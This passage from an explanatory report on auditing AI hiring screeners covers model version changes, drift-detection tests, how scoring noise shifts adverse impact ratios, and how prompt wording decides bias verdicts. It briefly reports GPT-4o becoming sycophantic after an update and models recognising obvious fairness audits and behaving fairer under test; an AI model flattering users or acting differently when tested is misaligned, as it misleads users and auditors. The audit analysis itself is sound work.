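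A second case is less certain. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports opposite results from the same test on a date-stamped GPT-4o snapshot in May and June 2026. It attributes the change to an unannounced update. But each month had only eight runs, and all eight in June scored exactly zero, which a fault in the test software could also explain.

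The widest survey suggests stability depends on who hosts the model. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, monitored 189 hosted models from 10 providers every hour for more than four months. They sent each model a single letter, recorded the probabilities of the most likely next words, and looked for lasting shifts. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and host. They found none in the 19 models on OpenAI's own service. When they asked four hosting providers about earlier suspected changes, two didn't answer and two said they couldn't share details, though one of these, Nebius, added that it makes changes regularly.

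Some changes come from faults. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) reports that bugs in its servers degraded some Claude answers between August 5 and September 5, 2025. At their peak, the bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, 2026). The problem looked like normal variation at first, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). A company that audited its screener that August would have tested a faulty system under the correct model name.

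Other changes happen in the software around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three such changes to the company's programming products in March and April 2026. The company lowered the default reasoning effort, a bug deleted the model's earlier reasoning, and a new instruction limited the length of answers. The instruction passed several weeks of internal testing, but broader tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation. Customers who used the models directly through the API were unaffected. An employer using a finished screener is more like the users of those products, because the vendor controls the settings and instructions.

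Testing before release doesn't catch everything either. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT and made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too eager to agree with users. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) says most of the company's tests looked good, but none of its release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI expected a subtle change and didn't announce it proactively. It began to roll the update back three days after completing it.

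### Talenteria's monthly releases

Changes can accumulate quickly in one product. Talenteria told Privacy International that it releases a new version about once a month, and that a release may include a new model or new scoring logic. The company has moved to OpenAI's GPT-5 family of models and changed its scoring, which used to start from broad categories such as work experience, skills and education and now extracts specific requirements from each job description.

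If these changes make Privacy International's results out of date, they also make a favourable audit from the same weeks out of date. Yet an employer in New York could rely on that audit for a year, during which there would be about twelve releases.

A good test result may survive an update meant to improve the product, but the evidence on version changes gives no reason to assume it will. The vendor could check by running the old test again on the new version. Talenteria says that it can't comment conclusively on individual results without Privacy International's test data and configuration details. That is reasonable, and an employer should keep those details for its own audits for the same reason.

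According to the same reply, some customers use their own OpenAI account and choose from the supported models. Two employers with the same product may therefore run different models, and an audit of one doesn't cover the other. The term "GPT-5 family" doesn't identify a version either. It could mean the original GPT-5, which OpenAI will shut down on December 11, 2026, or GPT-5.1, which remains available until April 2027.

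### How to detect a change

An assessor can detect many changes without any help from the vendor:

1. Choose a few hundred real cases, including plenty near the cut-off, and store the exact text.
2. At the time of the assessment, run each case twice on the same day, several hours apart.
3. Every month, run each case twice again, with the same instructions, settings and order.
4. Compare the agreement between dates with the agreement between same-day runs.

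Suppose same-day runs agree 97% of the time and runs on different dates agree 91%. The extra disagreement suggests something has changed, but the assessor needs to rule out chance. A simple test is available if there are two runs on each of two dates.

Every case now has four decisions. If all four agree, the case provides no evidence of a change. If one differs from the other three, it adds equally to both kinds of disagreement, so only cases with two passes and two rejections are useful. If nothing has changed, the two passes are equally likely to be any two of the four runs. There are six such pairs, and in two of them both passes fall on the same date. About a third of these cases should therefore split by date, with both passes on one date and both rejections on the other.

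Suppose the assessor ran 200 cases. All four decisions agree in 177 of them, one decision differs in 8, and the decisions split two against two in 15. In 13 of those 15, the split is by date, with both decisions from one date differing from both decisions from the other. Pairs of decisions from the same date therefore agree 97% of the time, and pairs from different dates agree 91% of the time. If nothing had changed, about 5 of the 15 would split by date, and the chance of 13 or more would be about 1 in 32,000, so the system has almost certainly changed.

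With only 50 cases, the same percentages could come from three cases that split by date and three in which one decision differs. If the model has not changed, the chance of all three two-against-two cases splitting by date is 1 in 27, which is weak evidence when the assessor repeats the test every month. With a 5% threshold, twelve monthly tests could produce at least one false alarm in up to 46% of years when nothing changes. A threshold of 0.4% lowers this to about 5%, but at least five cases then have to split by date before the test can signal a change. A set of 200 cases would usually miss an update that altered 1% of decisions, because only about two of its cases would change.

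The test assumes that the runs differ only in their date, which can easily be false. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026), every chatbot's scores differed more between consecutive days than between two runs on the same day. But the order of the questions also changed from day to day, and the paper concludes that this was the most likely cause. Server load can have a similar effect, so same-day runs should be hours apart. Before relying on the test, the assessor should try it on a few dates when the vendor confirms that nothing changed.

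If the test detects a change, the assessor should check which way the decisions changed. When nearly all the changed cases went from pass to reject, the model has probably become stricter and the cut-off may need to move. Changes in both directions suggest that the model now weighs the cases differently, which a new cut-off won't fix.

An organisation that calls the model directly can add a much cheaper test for model changes. The 2026 paper by Chauvin and colleagues uses prompts for which two possible next words are almost exactly tied. At temperature zero, the model answers such a prompt sometimes with one word and sometimes with the other. Even a tiny change to the model tends to break the tie, so that one of the words no longer appears. The method finds these prompts by sending many very short inputs three times each and keeping those that get more than one answer. It then samples each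 chosen prompt 50 times as a reference and three times at every later check.

They found such prompts on about three-quarters of the 131 hosted models they tried. They monitored an earlier group of 53 for 23 days and saw lasting changes in eight. In one case, the host, Together AI, had redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different model. It had published the change, but a customer who didn't read the changelog could have missed it. Hourly monitoring would cost about 50 cents per model per year.

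This alarm can't show whether any applicant's decision changed. It may go off after a harmless software update, and it won't detect a new cut-off or parser. An organisation should use it to decide when to run the full set of cases early.

### When to reassess

Some changes require a full reassessment, which repeats the stability tests and recalculates the selection rates for each group. Others need only a partial reassessment of the parts they could affect.

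| Change | First step | When to do a full reassessment |
|---|---|---|
| New generation of model, or another provider's model | Full reassessment | Always |
| Minor update to the same model | Run the stored cases on both versions | More decisions change than the organisation agreed to accept |
| New instructions, settings, retrieved documents or host | Run the stored cases before and after | The same |
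| New parser | Run it on the stored answers | Many recorded decisions change |
| New cut-off | Recalculate from the stored scores | A group's selection rate drops noticeably |
| Unexplained signal from the monthly test | Ask the vendor what changed | The vendor can't or won't explain it |
| New kind of job or applicant | Collect new cases | Always |

The organisation can run two of these checks without the model if it kept the answers and scores. If the job or the applicants change, it needs new cases, because the stored set represents last year's applicants and can't reveal problems with different ones. The law may require a reassessment at other times, and those deadlines apply whatever the tests show.

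After a model update, an assessor who reruns only borderline cases to save money may miss changed decisions in cases that were comfortably above the cut-off. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) looked for answers that an older model got right and its replacement got wrong, mostly across updates of small open-weight models. The older model's low confidence explained only some of these errors, and no other single measure worked for every task and update.

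An organisation has to compare the old and new models before the old one retires, because nobody can run it afterwards. Customers of Claude Opus 4.5 learned on November 23, 2026 that it would retire on January 22, 2027, which gave them 60 days to choose a replacement, run both models on the same cases, and finish any reassessment. An organisation that has its test cases ready can do this easily, but one that has to commission an auditor first may run out of time.

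### Approving changes in advance

Reassessing a product from scratch after every monthly release would be impractical. A method that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses for medical devices could be adapted. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its device, describing the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, and how the changes could affect benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, provided it follows the plan. A significant change outside the plan needs the usual review.

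A plan for a CV screener might cover minor updates to the same model and edits to the instructions that don't change the hiring criteria. Before each change, the vendor would run 1,000 stored cases twice on each version. The vendor could make the change if the disagreement rate between versions was no more than two percentage points above the rate between runs of the same version, and if no group's selection rate dropped by more than two percentage points. The plan would not cover new criteria, a new cut-off or another provider's model.

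Each new version has to be compared with the one the assessor originally tested, as well as with the previous release. If every monthly release changes 2% of decisions, each one passes a test against the release before it, but after a year up to 24% of decisions could differ from the original version's.

Hiring has no equivalent of the FDA to approve the limits. A vendor that sets its own limits could make them loose enough to cover almost any update, so the employer or an independent auditor should agree on them with the vendor in advance. In the EU, a provider could include the agreed plan in its original assessment under the AI Act.

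### When to keep a version and when to update

Pinning preserves the system's existing behaviour, including its mistakes. A pinned screener that undervalues applicants with career breaks will keep doing so until someone changes it. Pinning also doesn't remove variation between runs. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) compared two fixed versions of Claude Sonnet as judges of other models' answers. On repeated runs, one changed its verdict on 5.16% of items and the other on 14.71%. An organisation that pins the less stable version still has a serious consistency problem.

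A customer can keep using a pinned model after its retirement date only in special cases. For example, OpenAI sometimes sells dedicated capacity for this. An organisation can also run an open-weight model on its own servers, where no outside company can replace it, but the organisation then has to maintain those servers.

An employer can't hold a vendor to a pinned version if the vendor keeps its versions secret. Monthly tests can show that something changed, but not what changed. The employer needs a contract that names the snapshot, requires notice before any change, and provides access to the old and new versions at the same time.

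An old version can also be the worse choice. Newer models are usually more capable, and some handle the same task much more consistently. When Anthropic investigated the bug that deleted its model's reasoning, Claude Opus 4.7 found the fault in the code and Opus 4.6 did not. An employer that had pinned one of the older screening models that favoured white applicants would have kept that bias. But Yu and colleagues found no consistent improvement from newer versions when the instructions stayed the same, so an organisation can't assume that an update will help with its own task.

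Most organisations should pin a version between assessments and update on a schedule that leaves time for testing. But they should install an urgent safety or security fix at once and run the stored cases straight afterwards, because waiting could do more harm than a few changed decisions.

While both versions are available, an employer can also use them to protect individual applicants. Sheng and Lu suggest sending risky cases back to the old model, but the employer could instead run both versions and have a person decide the cases where they disagree. With 1,000 applicants and 6% disagreement, that person would read 60 CVs.

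## What instability does to an adverse impact ratio

How far instability moves an adverse impact ratio depends on whether it affects applicants one at a time or all together.

### Independent noise and shared shifts

Noise is independent if one applicant's luck has no bearing on another's. Suppose a system with a noise rate of 10% decides 1,000 applications. The number of applicants who pass varies between runs by about 9 or 10, so the selection rate varies by about one percentage point. With 100,000 applications, the selection rate varies by only a tenth of a point. Independent noise therefore averages out in a large group, and the group's selection rate is nearly the same in each run.

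A new prompt or model version can shift every score. Suppose the scores of groups A and B follow bell curves of equal width, and the cut-off passes 30% of A and 20% of B, a ratio of 0.67. If a new version lowers every score by half a standard deviation, the pass rates fall to 15.3% and 9.0%, and the ratio falls to 0.59. If it instead raises every score by one standard deviation, the rates rise to 68.3% and 56.3%, and the ratio rises to 0.82. The applicants' ranking is the same in all three cases. Testing more applicants would only measure the shifted ratio more precisely.

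Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, expresses this difference as a formula for the variance of an average result. Simplified to three terms, for *N* cases, *V* wordings of the prompt and *R* runs of each, it is:

variance = (case variance ÷ *N*) + (prompt variance ÷ *V*) + (rerun variance ÷ *NVR*)

A test with one prompt has *V* = 1, so the middle term stays the same however many cases the assessor adds. In Messing's simulations, confidence intervals that ignored such terms contained the true value less often as *N* grew, because they became too narrow.

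The full formula also has terms for the choice of model, which can matter more than the prompt. When three models judged the safety of chatbot answers, the choice of model accounted for 43.8% of the variance and the prompt's wording for less than 0.5%. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) reports a similar problem with models from seven providers. On average, only 34.4% of the variation in their scores came from differences between the texts they scored.

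### How independent noise raises the ratio

Averaging removes the scatter that independent noise causes, but the selection rate doesn't settle at its noise-free value. Let *s* be the share of a group that a noise-free version of the system would pass, and *f* the noise rate. A single run passes 1 − *f* of those people, plus *f* of the people whom the noise-free version would reject:

observed rate = *s*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *s*)*f* = *f* + *s*(1 − 2*f*)

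With noise-free rates of 30% and 20%, this gives:

| Noise rate *f* | Group A | Group B | Ratio | Chance that two runs disagree, 2*f*(1 − *f*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 20% | 0.67 | 0% |
| 5% | 32% | 23% | 0.72 | 9.5% |
| 10% | 34% | 26% | 0.76 | 18% |
| 20% | 38% | 32% | 0.84 | 32% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 50% |

The ratio rises because the formula first multiplies both rates by 1 − 2*f*, which doesn't change their ratio, and then adds *f* to each, which moves the ratio closer to 1. In this example, the system passes the four-fifths rule once the noise rate exceeds one in seven. At that noise rate, two runs give different decisions for roughly a quarter of applicants.

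A noise-free version of the system would pass 200 of 1,000 applicants from group B. At a noise rate of 20%, the system passes 160 of those 200 and 160 of the other 800, so half of the successful applicants from group B pass only because of noise. The same is true of 140 of the 380 successful applicants from group A.

The formula assumes that everyone faces the same noise rate, but scoring noise mostly affects people near the cut-off. Suppose the two bell curves describe noise-free scores, and each run adds enough noise to lower the intraclass correlation within each group to 0.84, the figure in the earlier SEM example. The selection rates become 31.5% and 22.0%, and the ratio is 0.70. Two runs disagree on about 15% of applicants. Treating that disagreement as evenly spread, the formula would give a ratio of 0.75, so it overstates the effect of noise when most of the decisions that change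 are close calls.

### Why removing noise can turn a pass into a failure

The ratio of 0.84 in the table correctly describes the decisions people received, so an auditor who has to report on those decisions should include it.

The measured ratio is a poor guide to the next version, though. If an update removes the noise and changes nothing else, the ratio drops from 0.84 to 0.67, and the employer may blame the new model for a disparity that the old one also had. An update that only adds noise would look like an improvement in fairness, so a vendor could raise a low ratio by raising the temperature.

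An assessor can estimate what lies beneath the noise. If the flip rate between repeated runs is *F*, and every applicant has the same noise rate, then:

*f* = [1 − √(1 − 2*F*)] ÷ 2

*s* = (observed rate − *f*) ÷ (1 − 2*f*)

A flip rate of 32% implies a noise rate of 20%, and correcting for that noise turns observed rates of 38% and 32% back into 30% and 20%. But the method overcorrects when the noise is concentrated near the cut-off. In the bell-curve example, it would give a ratio of about 0.59 when the noise-free ratio is 0.67. Running each case several times and recalculating the ratio from the majority decisions is safer, because it doesn't assume that every case is equally noisy.

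The assessor should report both the ratio from single runs, because that is what applicants experience, and the ratio from majority decisions, because it better indicates what a steadier model would do. Priest also corrects for noise when measuring disparity, so that a rule doesn't score worse just because it is noisier.

### When only one group's decisions are noisy

The noise may not be equal. A screener might read foreign qualifications less reliably, for instance, so that its decisions on one group vary more. With a noise rate of 10% in one group and none in the other, the ratio can move either way:

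| Noise-free rates | Noisy group | Observed rates | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 30%, B 20% | B | A 30%, B 26% | 0.87 for B |
| A 30%, B 20% | A | A 34%, B 20% | 0.59 for B |
| A 20%, B 20% | B | A 20%, B 26% | 0.77 for A |
| A 80%, B 80% | B | A 80%, B 74% | 0.93 for B |

Noise pulls a group's selection rate towards 50%, so it helps groups whose rate is below 50% and hurts groups whose rate is above it. In the third row, noise produces a warning sign even though a noise-free version of the system would treat the groups identically.

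These calculations allow the number of successful applicants to grow, but many employers have a fixed number of places. Emelianov, Gast and colleagues (2020), in *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance*, analyse this case for two groups of equal quality, one of which has noisier scores. The employer selects the candidates with the highest scores. They prove that the noisier group gets more than its share of places when the employer selects under half of the candidates, and less when it selects over half.

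Suppose the groups are equally large and A's scores have no noise, while for B, noise contributes as much variance as real differences between candidates. With a fixed cut-off that 20% of A pass, about 28% of B pass, so A's ratio is 0.72. If there are places for only 20% of all candidates, the cut-off has to rise. About 16% of A and 24% of B get through, and A's ratio falls to 0.66. Some members of A now lose their places because of the noise in B's scores. With places for 80% of candidates, about 84% of A and 76% of B get through.

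In this model, an employer cannot defend such a gap as the result of choosing the best candidates. Emelianov and colleagues show that requiring equal selection rates raises the average quality of the people selected, because some high scores in the noisier group are due to luck. Their result assumes that the groups are equally good and that the scores are unbiased, and an employer would have to establish both separately.

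### How precise the ratio is

An adverse impact ratio also depends on which people happened to apply. Suppose an assessor tests 200 people from each group, and the system passes 60 from A and 40 from B. The ratio is 0.67. The usual way to find its 95% confidence interval, the range of underlying ratios reasonably compatible with the data, uses the standard error of the ratio's logarithm. For *n* people per group and selection rates *a* and *b*, this is:

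√[(1 − *a*) ÷ *na* + (1 − *b*) ÷ *nb*] = √(0.7 ÷ 60 + 0.8 ÷ 40) = 0.178

Multiplying 0.178 by 1.96 and taking the exponential gives 1.42. Dividing 0.67 by this factor gives the lower end of the interval, about 0.47, and multiplying gives the upper end, about 0.95. The true ratio could therefore be far below or well above the four-fifths line.

A significance test instead checks whether the two rates differ at all. The difference between 30% and 20%, divided by its standard error, is 2.31. This is above 1.96, the usual threshold for significance, so the result would fail an audit that looks for both a ratio below 0.80 and a significant difference.

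It can take less noise to pass that two-part test than to pass on the ratio alone. At a noise rate of 10%, the expected rates are 34% and 26%, and the ratio of 0.76 is still below the threshold. But the test statistic falls to 1.75, so the two-part test would no longer flag a typical sample of this size.

Published results often fall within this uncertainty. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025), a hiring-software vendor's comparison of its own product with language models, reports a ratio of 0.809 ± 0.040 for DeepSeek R1 and describes it as just above the threshold. The range runs from 0.77 to 0.85, so the data don't show whether the model is above or below the threshold. The vendor also argues that the language models' selection rates vary too widely for noise to explain the disparity. But a wide spread alone doesn't rule out noise, especially when the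 analysis divides people into many groups.

The more groups an audit compares, the more likely it is to find a large gap by chance. Suppose a system's true pass rate is 25% for every group, and an audit samples 200 applicants from each. With two groups, the lower observed rate would typically be about 0.87 of the higher one. With six groups, the lowest would typically be about 0.73 of the highest, which is below the four-fifths threshold. New York's audits often compare more than six groups.

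Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) found this mistake in an earlier draft of *AgentFairBench*. They gave language models profiles that were identical except for the name, which suggested one of six combinations of race and gender. They then compared the spread of the six scores with the difference between two repeated runs. The spread was about 2.4 times as large, which they first interpreted as substantial disparity. But they have since proved that, if the noise follows a bell curve, chance alone makes the spread of six equal groups about 2.25 times as large as a two-run difference.

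The corrected method compares the spread across six groups with the spread across six repeated runs. It also tests whether the group labels make a consistent difference, and the two checks can give different results. In four hiring tests, names had a small but significant effect without widening the spread beyond the noise. White male names scored lowest, by 0.16 to 0.31 of the standard deviation between runs. In two other tests, the spread was wide but the groups had no consistent order.

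### Why rerunning the same people helps little

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates the variance of a model's results into variance from differences between cases and variance from different answers to the same case. Running each applicant several times and averaging the results reduces only the second, so it can't remove the part of an interval's width that comes from differences between applicants.

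For yes-or-no decisions, the split is simple. If person *i* passes on a share *pᵢ* of runs, and the average for the group is *p*, then:

*p*(1 − *p*) = variance of *pᵢ* between people + average of *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*) within people

The within-person variance is half the flip rate, because two runs disagree about person *i* with probability 2*pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*). Suppose the flip rate is 10% in both groups of 200. Group A's total variance is 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21, of which 0.05 is within people and 0.16 is between them. Group B's total is 0.16, with 0.05 within people and 0.11 between them. Using *R* runs per person reduces only the within-person variance, from 0.05 to 0.05 ÷ *R*.

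| Test | 95% interval for a ratio of 0.67 |
|---|---|
| 200 people per group, one run each | 0.47–0.95 |
| 200 people per group, five runs each | 0.49–0.91 |
| 200 people per group, unlimited runs | 0.50–0.90 |
| 1,000 people per group, one run each | 0.57–0.78 |

Running the same 200 people through the model five times takes as many calls as running 1,000 people once, but it narrows the interval much less. Messing found the same on a set of general-knowledge questions, where asking each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as using the same budget for a better mix of questions and prompts.

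Reruns are more useful when the question concerns only the people already tested, as when an employer wants to know whether last month's 400 applicants faced a low ratio because of one unlucky run. Because the group is fixed, differences between people no longer add uncertainty. One run puts the average ratio for these 400 people at about 0.55 to 0.80, and further runs quickly narrow that range.

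Reruns also help when an assessor compares two models, or two names, on the same CVs. A strong CV tends to do well in both conditions, so much of the variation between people cancels out. Wang found that noise between runs usually accounts for most of the remaining variation. On a 164-question programming test, analysing the results as matched pairs reduced the smallest detectable difference between typical models from 11 to 8 percentage points. Averaging over reruns as well reduced it to 2–4 points.

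### Variance across retrained models

Researchers noticed a related problem in older prediction software before employers began to screen with language models. In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained the same kind of model on slightly different samples of the same data, typically producing 101 versions, and measured how often two versions agreed about a person. This rate of agreement, which they call self-consistency, equals one minus the flip rate between retrained versions.

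On COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, about half of people had a self-consistency below 0.7 with one common type of model. For nearly a quarter, it was about 0.5, so their prediction depended on which version of the model the developer happened to keep. But the average differences in error rates between racial groups were small.

Each group's error rate varied widely from one version of a model to another. A study that trained only a few versions could therefore find a large disparity by luck, and Cooper and colleagues conclude that this happened often in fairness research. Once they accounted for the variation, they found little difference in error rates between groups on most of the standard datasets, even without any method designed to make the models fairer.

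This result depends partly on leaving people out. The method takes a vote among the versions and makes no decision when too few agree, which would exclude almost half of the people in COMPAS for one type of model. But exclusion can't fully explain the result, because the average racial difference in false positives was also only 2.1 percentage points across individual logistic regression models on the same data, with nobody excluded.

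In these experiments, instability makes a fair process look unfair because each retrained model can shift many decisions at once, and testing more people can't average those shifts out. If a study reports the size of the gap regardless of which group it favours, random shifts in either direction also count as disparity. In the noise formula, instability makes an unequal process look fairer because the noise affects each person separately, which brings the expected selection rates closer together.

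Cooper and colleagues found that income predictions on an older census dataset were less consistent for men than for women, though they rarely saw such differences elsewhere.

An employer that audits one version of a language model is like a researcher who trained only one model, except that the employer can't ask the provider for a hundred more. *Bias and Volatility* (2024) divides a language model's risk of discrimination into the average stereotype the model expresses and the variation around that average. In the 12 models it tested, which are now old, the average was the main source of risk. Training on human feedback reduced the average stereotype but increased the variation.

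### Pooling jobs together

Combining applicants for several jobs gives a larger sample and a more precise ratio, but it can hide the disparity the assessment is meant to find. Suppose a system passes 40% of group A's applicants for warehouse jobs and 40% for finance jobs, while the rates for group B are 50% and 30%. If each group has as many warehouse applicants as finance applicants, both groups have a pooled rate of 40% and the ratio is 1.00. In finance alone, the ratio for B is 0.75.

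*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) shows this happening in real data. The study covers about 4 million applications for 1,746 positions at 156 employers, all screened by one vendor between 2018 and 2022. The vendor's software scored applicants' performance in online games and didn't use a language model. Across all positions, it recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. Every other racial group's pooled ratio was also above 0.80.

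The researchers then analysed each position separately, counting adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.80 and the difference was statistically significant. They found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.6% of the positions with enough data, and those positions received about 26% of all applications from Black applicants. Opposite patterns in different jobs can cancel out in the pooled figure, as the researchers explain in their Stanford HAI summary, *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*.

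Testing hundreds of positions also produces false positives. Before the researchers corrected for the number of tests, 17.6% of positions showed adverse impact against Black applicants. An assessor who splits the results by job should make the same kind of correction and report each ratio's confidence interval, because the interval is wider for jobs with fewer applicants. If a job has too few applicants to support a conclusion, the assessor should say so instead of relying on the pooled ratio.

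## When the wording of the audit decides the fairness verdict

An adverse impact ratio depends on the prompt as well as on the applicants. Two auditors can test the same model on the same CVs, make no mistakes, and still reach opposite verdicts because they worded the prompt differently.

Suppose one auditor asks a model, "Does this applicant meet the requirements?" and another asks, "Should we interview this applicant?" Each runs 5,000 CVs from each of two groups. The first gets selection rates of 60% and 50%, a ratio of 0.83. The second gets 30% and 22%, a ratio of 0.73. Both 95% confidence intervals exclude the 0.80 threshold, so a larger sample wouldn't settle the disagreement.

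The second question may simply be stricter. As in the earlier bell-curve example, a stricter standard can lower the ratio without changing how the model ranks anyone, and these figures fit that explanation. The new wording may instead change how the model treats the two groups. If the model gives scores, an auditor can check by setting the cut-offs so that both prompts pass the same share of applicants overall. If the ratios then agree, the difference came only from strictness.

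### How answer formats change bias scores

Much of the evidence comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. BBQ, the set of questions about social groups that Mozo Quesada and colleagues used, is a common benchmark for bias. *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (Tang, Truong and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the layout of such questions affects a model's score.

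The researchers tested 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on BBQ and on a second benchmark, which checks whether a model recognises when it should treat groups differently. They kept the questions the same but presented the answer choices in 11 formats, such as letters, numbers or bullets, and asked for the answer either before or after the reasoning. They ran each of the resulting 22 versions five times.

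For each model and topic, the 110 scores varied with the choice of version and between repeated runs. The choice of version accounted for a median of 55% and 61% of the variance in the two BBQ scores, and 85% and 90% in the two scores from the other benchmark.

These figures are somewhat too high, because averages of five noisy runs differ even when the format has no effect. With 22 versions and five runs of each, chance alone would account for about 19% of the variance (21 ÷ 109). Correcting for this lowers the medians to about 44%, 52%, 81% and 88%, which are still large.

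The problem also affects strong models. For one score on the second benchmark, the format had a significant effect in 103 of 104 combinations of model and topic, so it must have affected GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on nearly every topic.

A factor can explain a large share of the variance and still change the score only slightly, so the range of scores matters too. BBQ scores run from −1 to 1, and zero means no bias in either direction. On questions about physical appearance, GLM 4.7 Flash scored +0.122 with one version and −0.002 with another. By the benchmark's usual formula, a score of +0.122 means about 56% of the answers naming a group followed the stereotype.

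Tang and colleagues describe this as a 57-fold range, but the ratio is so large mainly because −0.002 is almost zero. On gender identity, the same model's scores ranged from +0.091 to +0.224, which is a ratio of only 2.5 but a slightly larger difference. The difference between two bias scores is therefore more informative than their ratio.

In four of the 18 comparisons for GLM 4.7 Flash, the largest and smallest scores had opposite signs, but the smaller one was never more than 0.005 from zero. The results ranged from clearly biased to roughly neutral. Two auditors could therefore disagree about whether the model is biased, but the results don't show that they would disagree about which group it favours.

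The format also changed how the models ranked, and some moved from one end of the ranking to the other. An employer that used a single format to choose the "least biased" model might have chosen a different one if the options had bullets instead of letters.

### One model and four kinds of prompt

The task in the prompt can matter as much as its layout. In *Position*, Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026) used four kinds of prompt to have Qwen2.5-7B, a small and now old model, write about Christian and Muslim men and women in four occupations. They flagged the model if more than 5% of the texts about any one group contained a stereotype keyword.

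| Kind of prompt | Highest rate in any group | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Describe a job applicant | 6.5% | Flagged |
| Continue a story | 23% | Flagged |
| List points about a workplace incident | 13% | Flagged |
| Write an HR memo | 4% | Not flagged |

The story prompt produced rates above 5% for all four groups, and the memo prompt for none. Random variation can't explain that contrast, because the highest rate stayed between 9.4% and 12.5% when the researchers changed only the random seed.

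The result for job applicants is much less certain. Each group's rate comes from 200 texts, so the difference between 6.5% and 4% is only 13 texts versus 8. Taking the highest of four rates also makes false alarms likely. If the true rate were 4% in every group, at least one group would exceed 5% by chance in about 55% of audits.

The rule also doesn't measure disparities between groups. It would flag a model that wrote stereotypes equally often about everyone. When the researchers combined all four kinds of prompt, the gaps between groups were small. Their audit is good evidence that the prompt can determine whether a model fails a test for harmful content, but weaker evidence about unequal treatment.

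The four prompts also set different tasks. An employer that uses a model to write HR memos has little reason to care how the model continues stories. The conflicting results are a problem mainly when someone treats one as a verdict on "the model" and applies it to a different task.

### Averages that hide opposite effects

Using several prompts helps, but averaging their results can hide effects that cancel out. In *Say It Another Way*, Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025) reworded BBQ questions in five controlled ways, including substituting synonyms, making the style more formal, and rewriting in African American English. Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell by only 0.12% on average across all five, but formal style raised it by 1.92% and synonyms lowered it by 1.6%.

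Differences between topics were larger. For Gemma 3 12B, the most accurate of the nine models, switching between active and passive sentences lowered accuracy on disability questions by 7.34% and raised it on sexual orientation questions by 3.1%. Some of this may come from faulty rewrites. When people checked the filtering software, they judged only 43% of the active-passive rewrites it had accepted to be valid.

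These are changes in accuracy, and the models are all old. Average changes in the bias scores were at most 0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1, so the study doesn't show that rewording reversed a fairness verdict. But it illustrates why an assessor should report each type of rewording separately. If formal writing helps applicants and informal writing hurts them, an average close to zero would hide the harm to people who write informally.

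### Prompts that look like tests

A prompt can also contain clues that it is a test of bias. Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, had six open models choose pronouns for people with physical attributes such as long hair or a moustache. Some prompts mentioned gender or gave an explicit instruction, as bias tests often do, and others did neither. The models used "they" more often and "he" less often when the prompts contained these clues.

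Gao and Kreiss made gender more prominent in the prompts of two earlier bias benchmarks. The bias scores shifted significantly, and in some cases the direction of the bias reversed.

Part of this is unsurprising because one pair of prompts made different requests, one for the first "word" that came to mind and the other for the first "gendered pronoun". Gao and Kreiss point out that the results don't show that the models detected the test. The models may have learned from their training data that text about gender tends to use neutral pronouns. Whatever the cause, an obvious bias test can make a model look fairer than it is in ordinary use.

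A model can recognise a fairness test when it sees two matched CVs at once. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found that models almost always recognised a transparent audit. When two applications differed only in the applicant's race or only in a hobby, the models declared a tie every time. Such a tie reveals little about how a model would compare two real applicants, whose CVs differ in many ways. An assessor can make the test less obvious by submitting matched CVs in separate sessions, mixed in with ordinary applications.

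### Four audits of Jev

Jev, the System One decision model in Priest's complaints study, shows how the design of an audit can affect its result. Mozo Quesada and colleagues describe four bias audits of it that disagree. One is by the vendor Anthus, and two are by the GitHub users Pawarbi and Tapesymbolstate. The fourth is by Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*

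| Audit | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthus | Swapped pronouns | Verdicts shifted by 1–18% across Jev and the open model Laya, and Laya's adverse impact ratio fell below 0.80 |
| Pawarbi | 150 scenarios with changed demographic details, and 1,012 BBQ questions | No demographic effect |
| Tapesymbolstate | Stereotype questions without a "don't know" option | Confident stereotyped answers |
| Imperatrice and colleagues | Tests of reasoning errors, and a pricing task | Small demographic gaps in prices, but option order and irrelevant numbers changed answers |

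The second and third audits could both be right. Pawarbi traced the lack of an effect partly to the "don't know" option, which Jev chose when the alternatives were close. When Tapesymbolstate removed that option, Jev chose stereotyped answers with a confidence of 0.79. Which audit is relevant depends on how an organisation uses the model. A screener that must choose "interview" or "reject" is more like the third audit, while one that can refer a case to a recruiter is more like the second.

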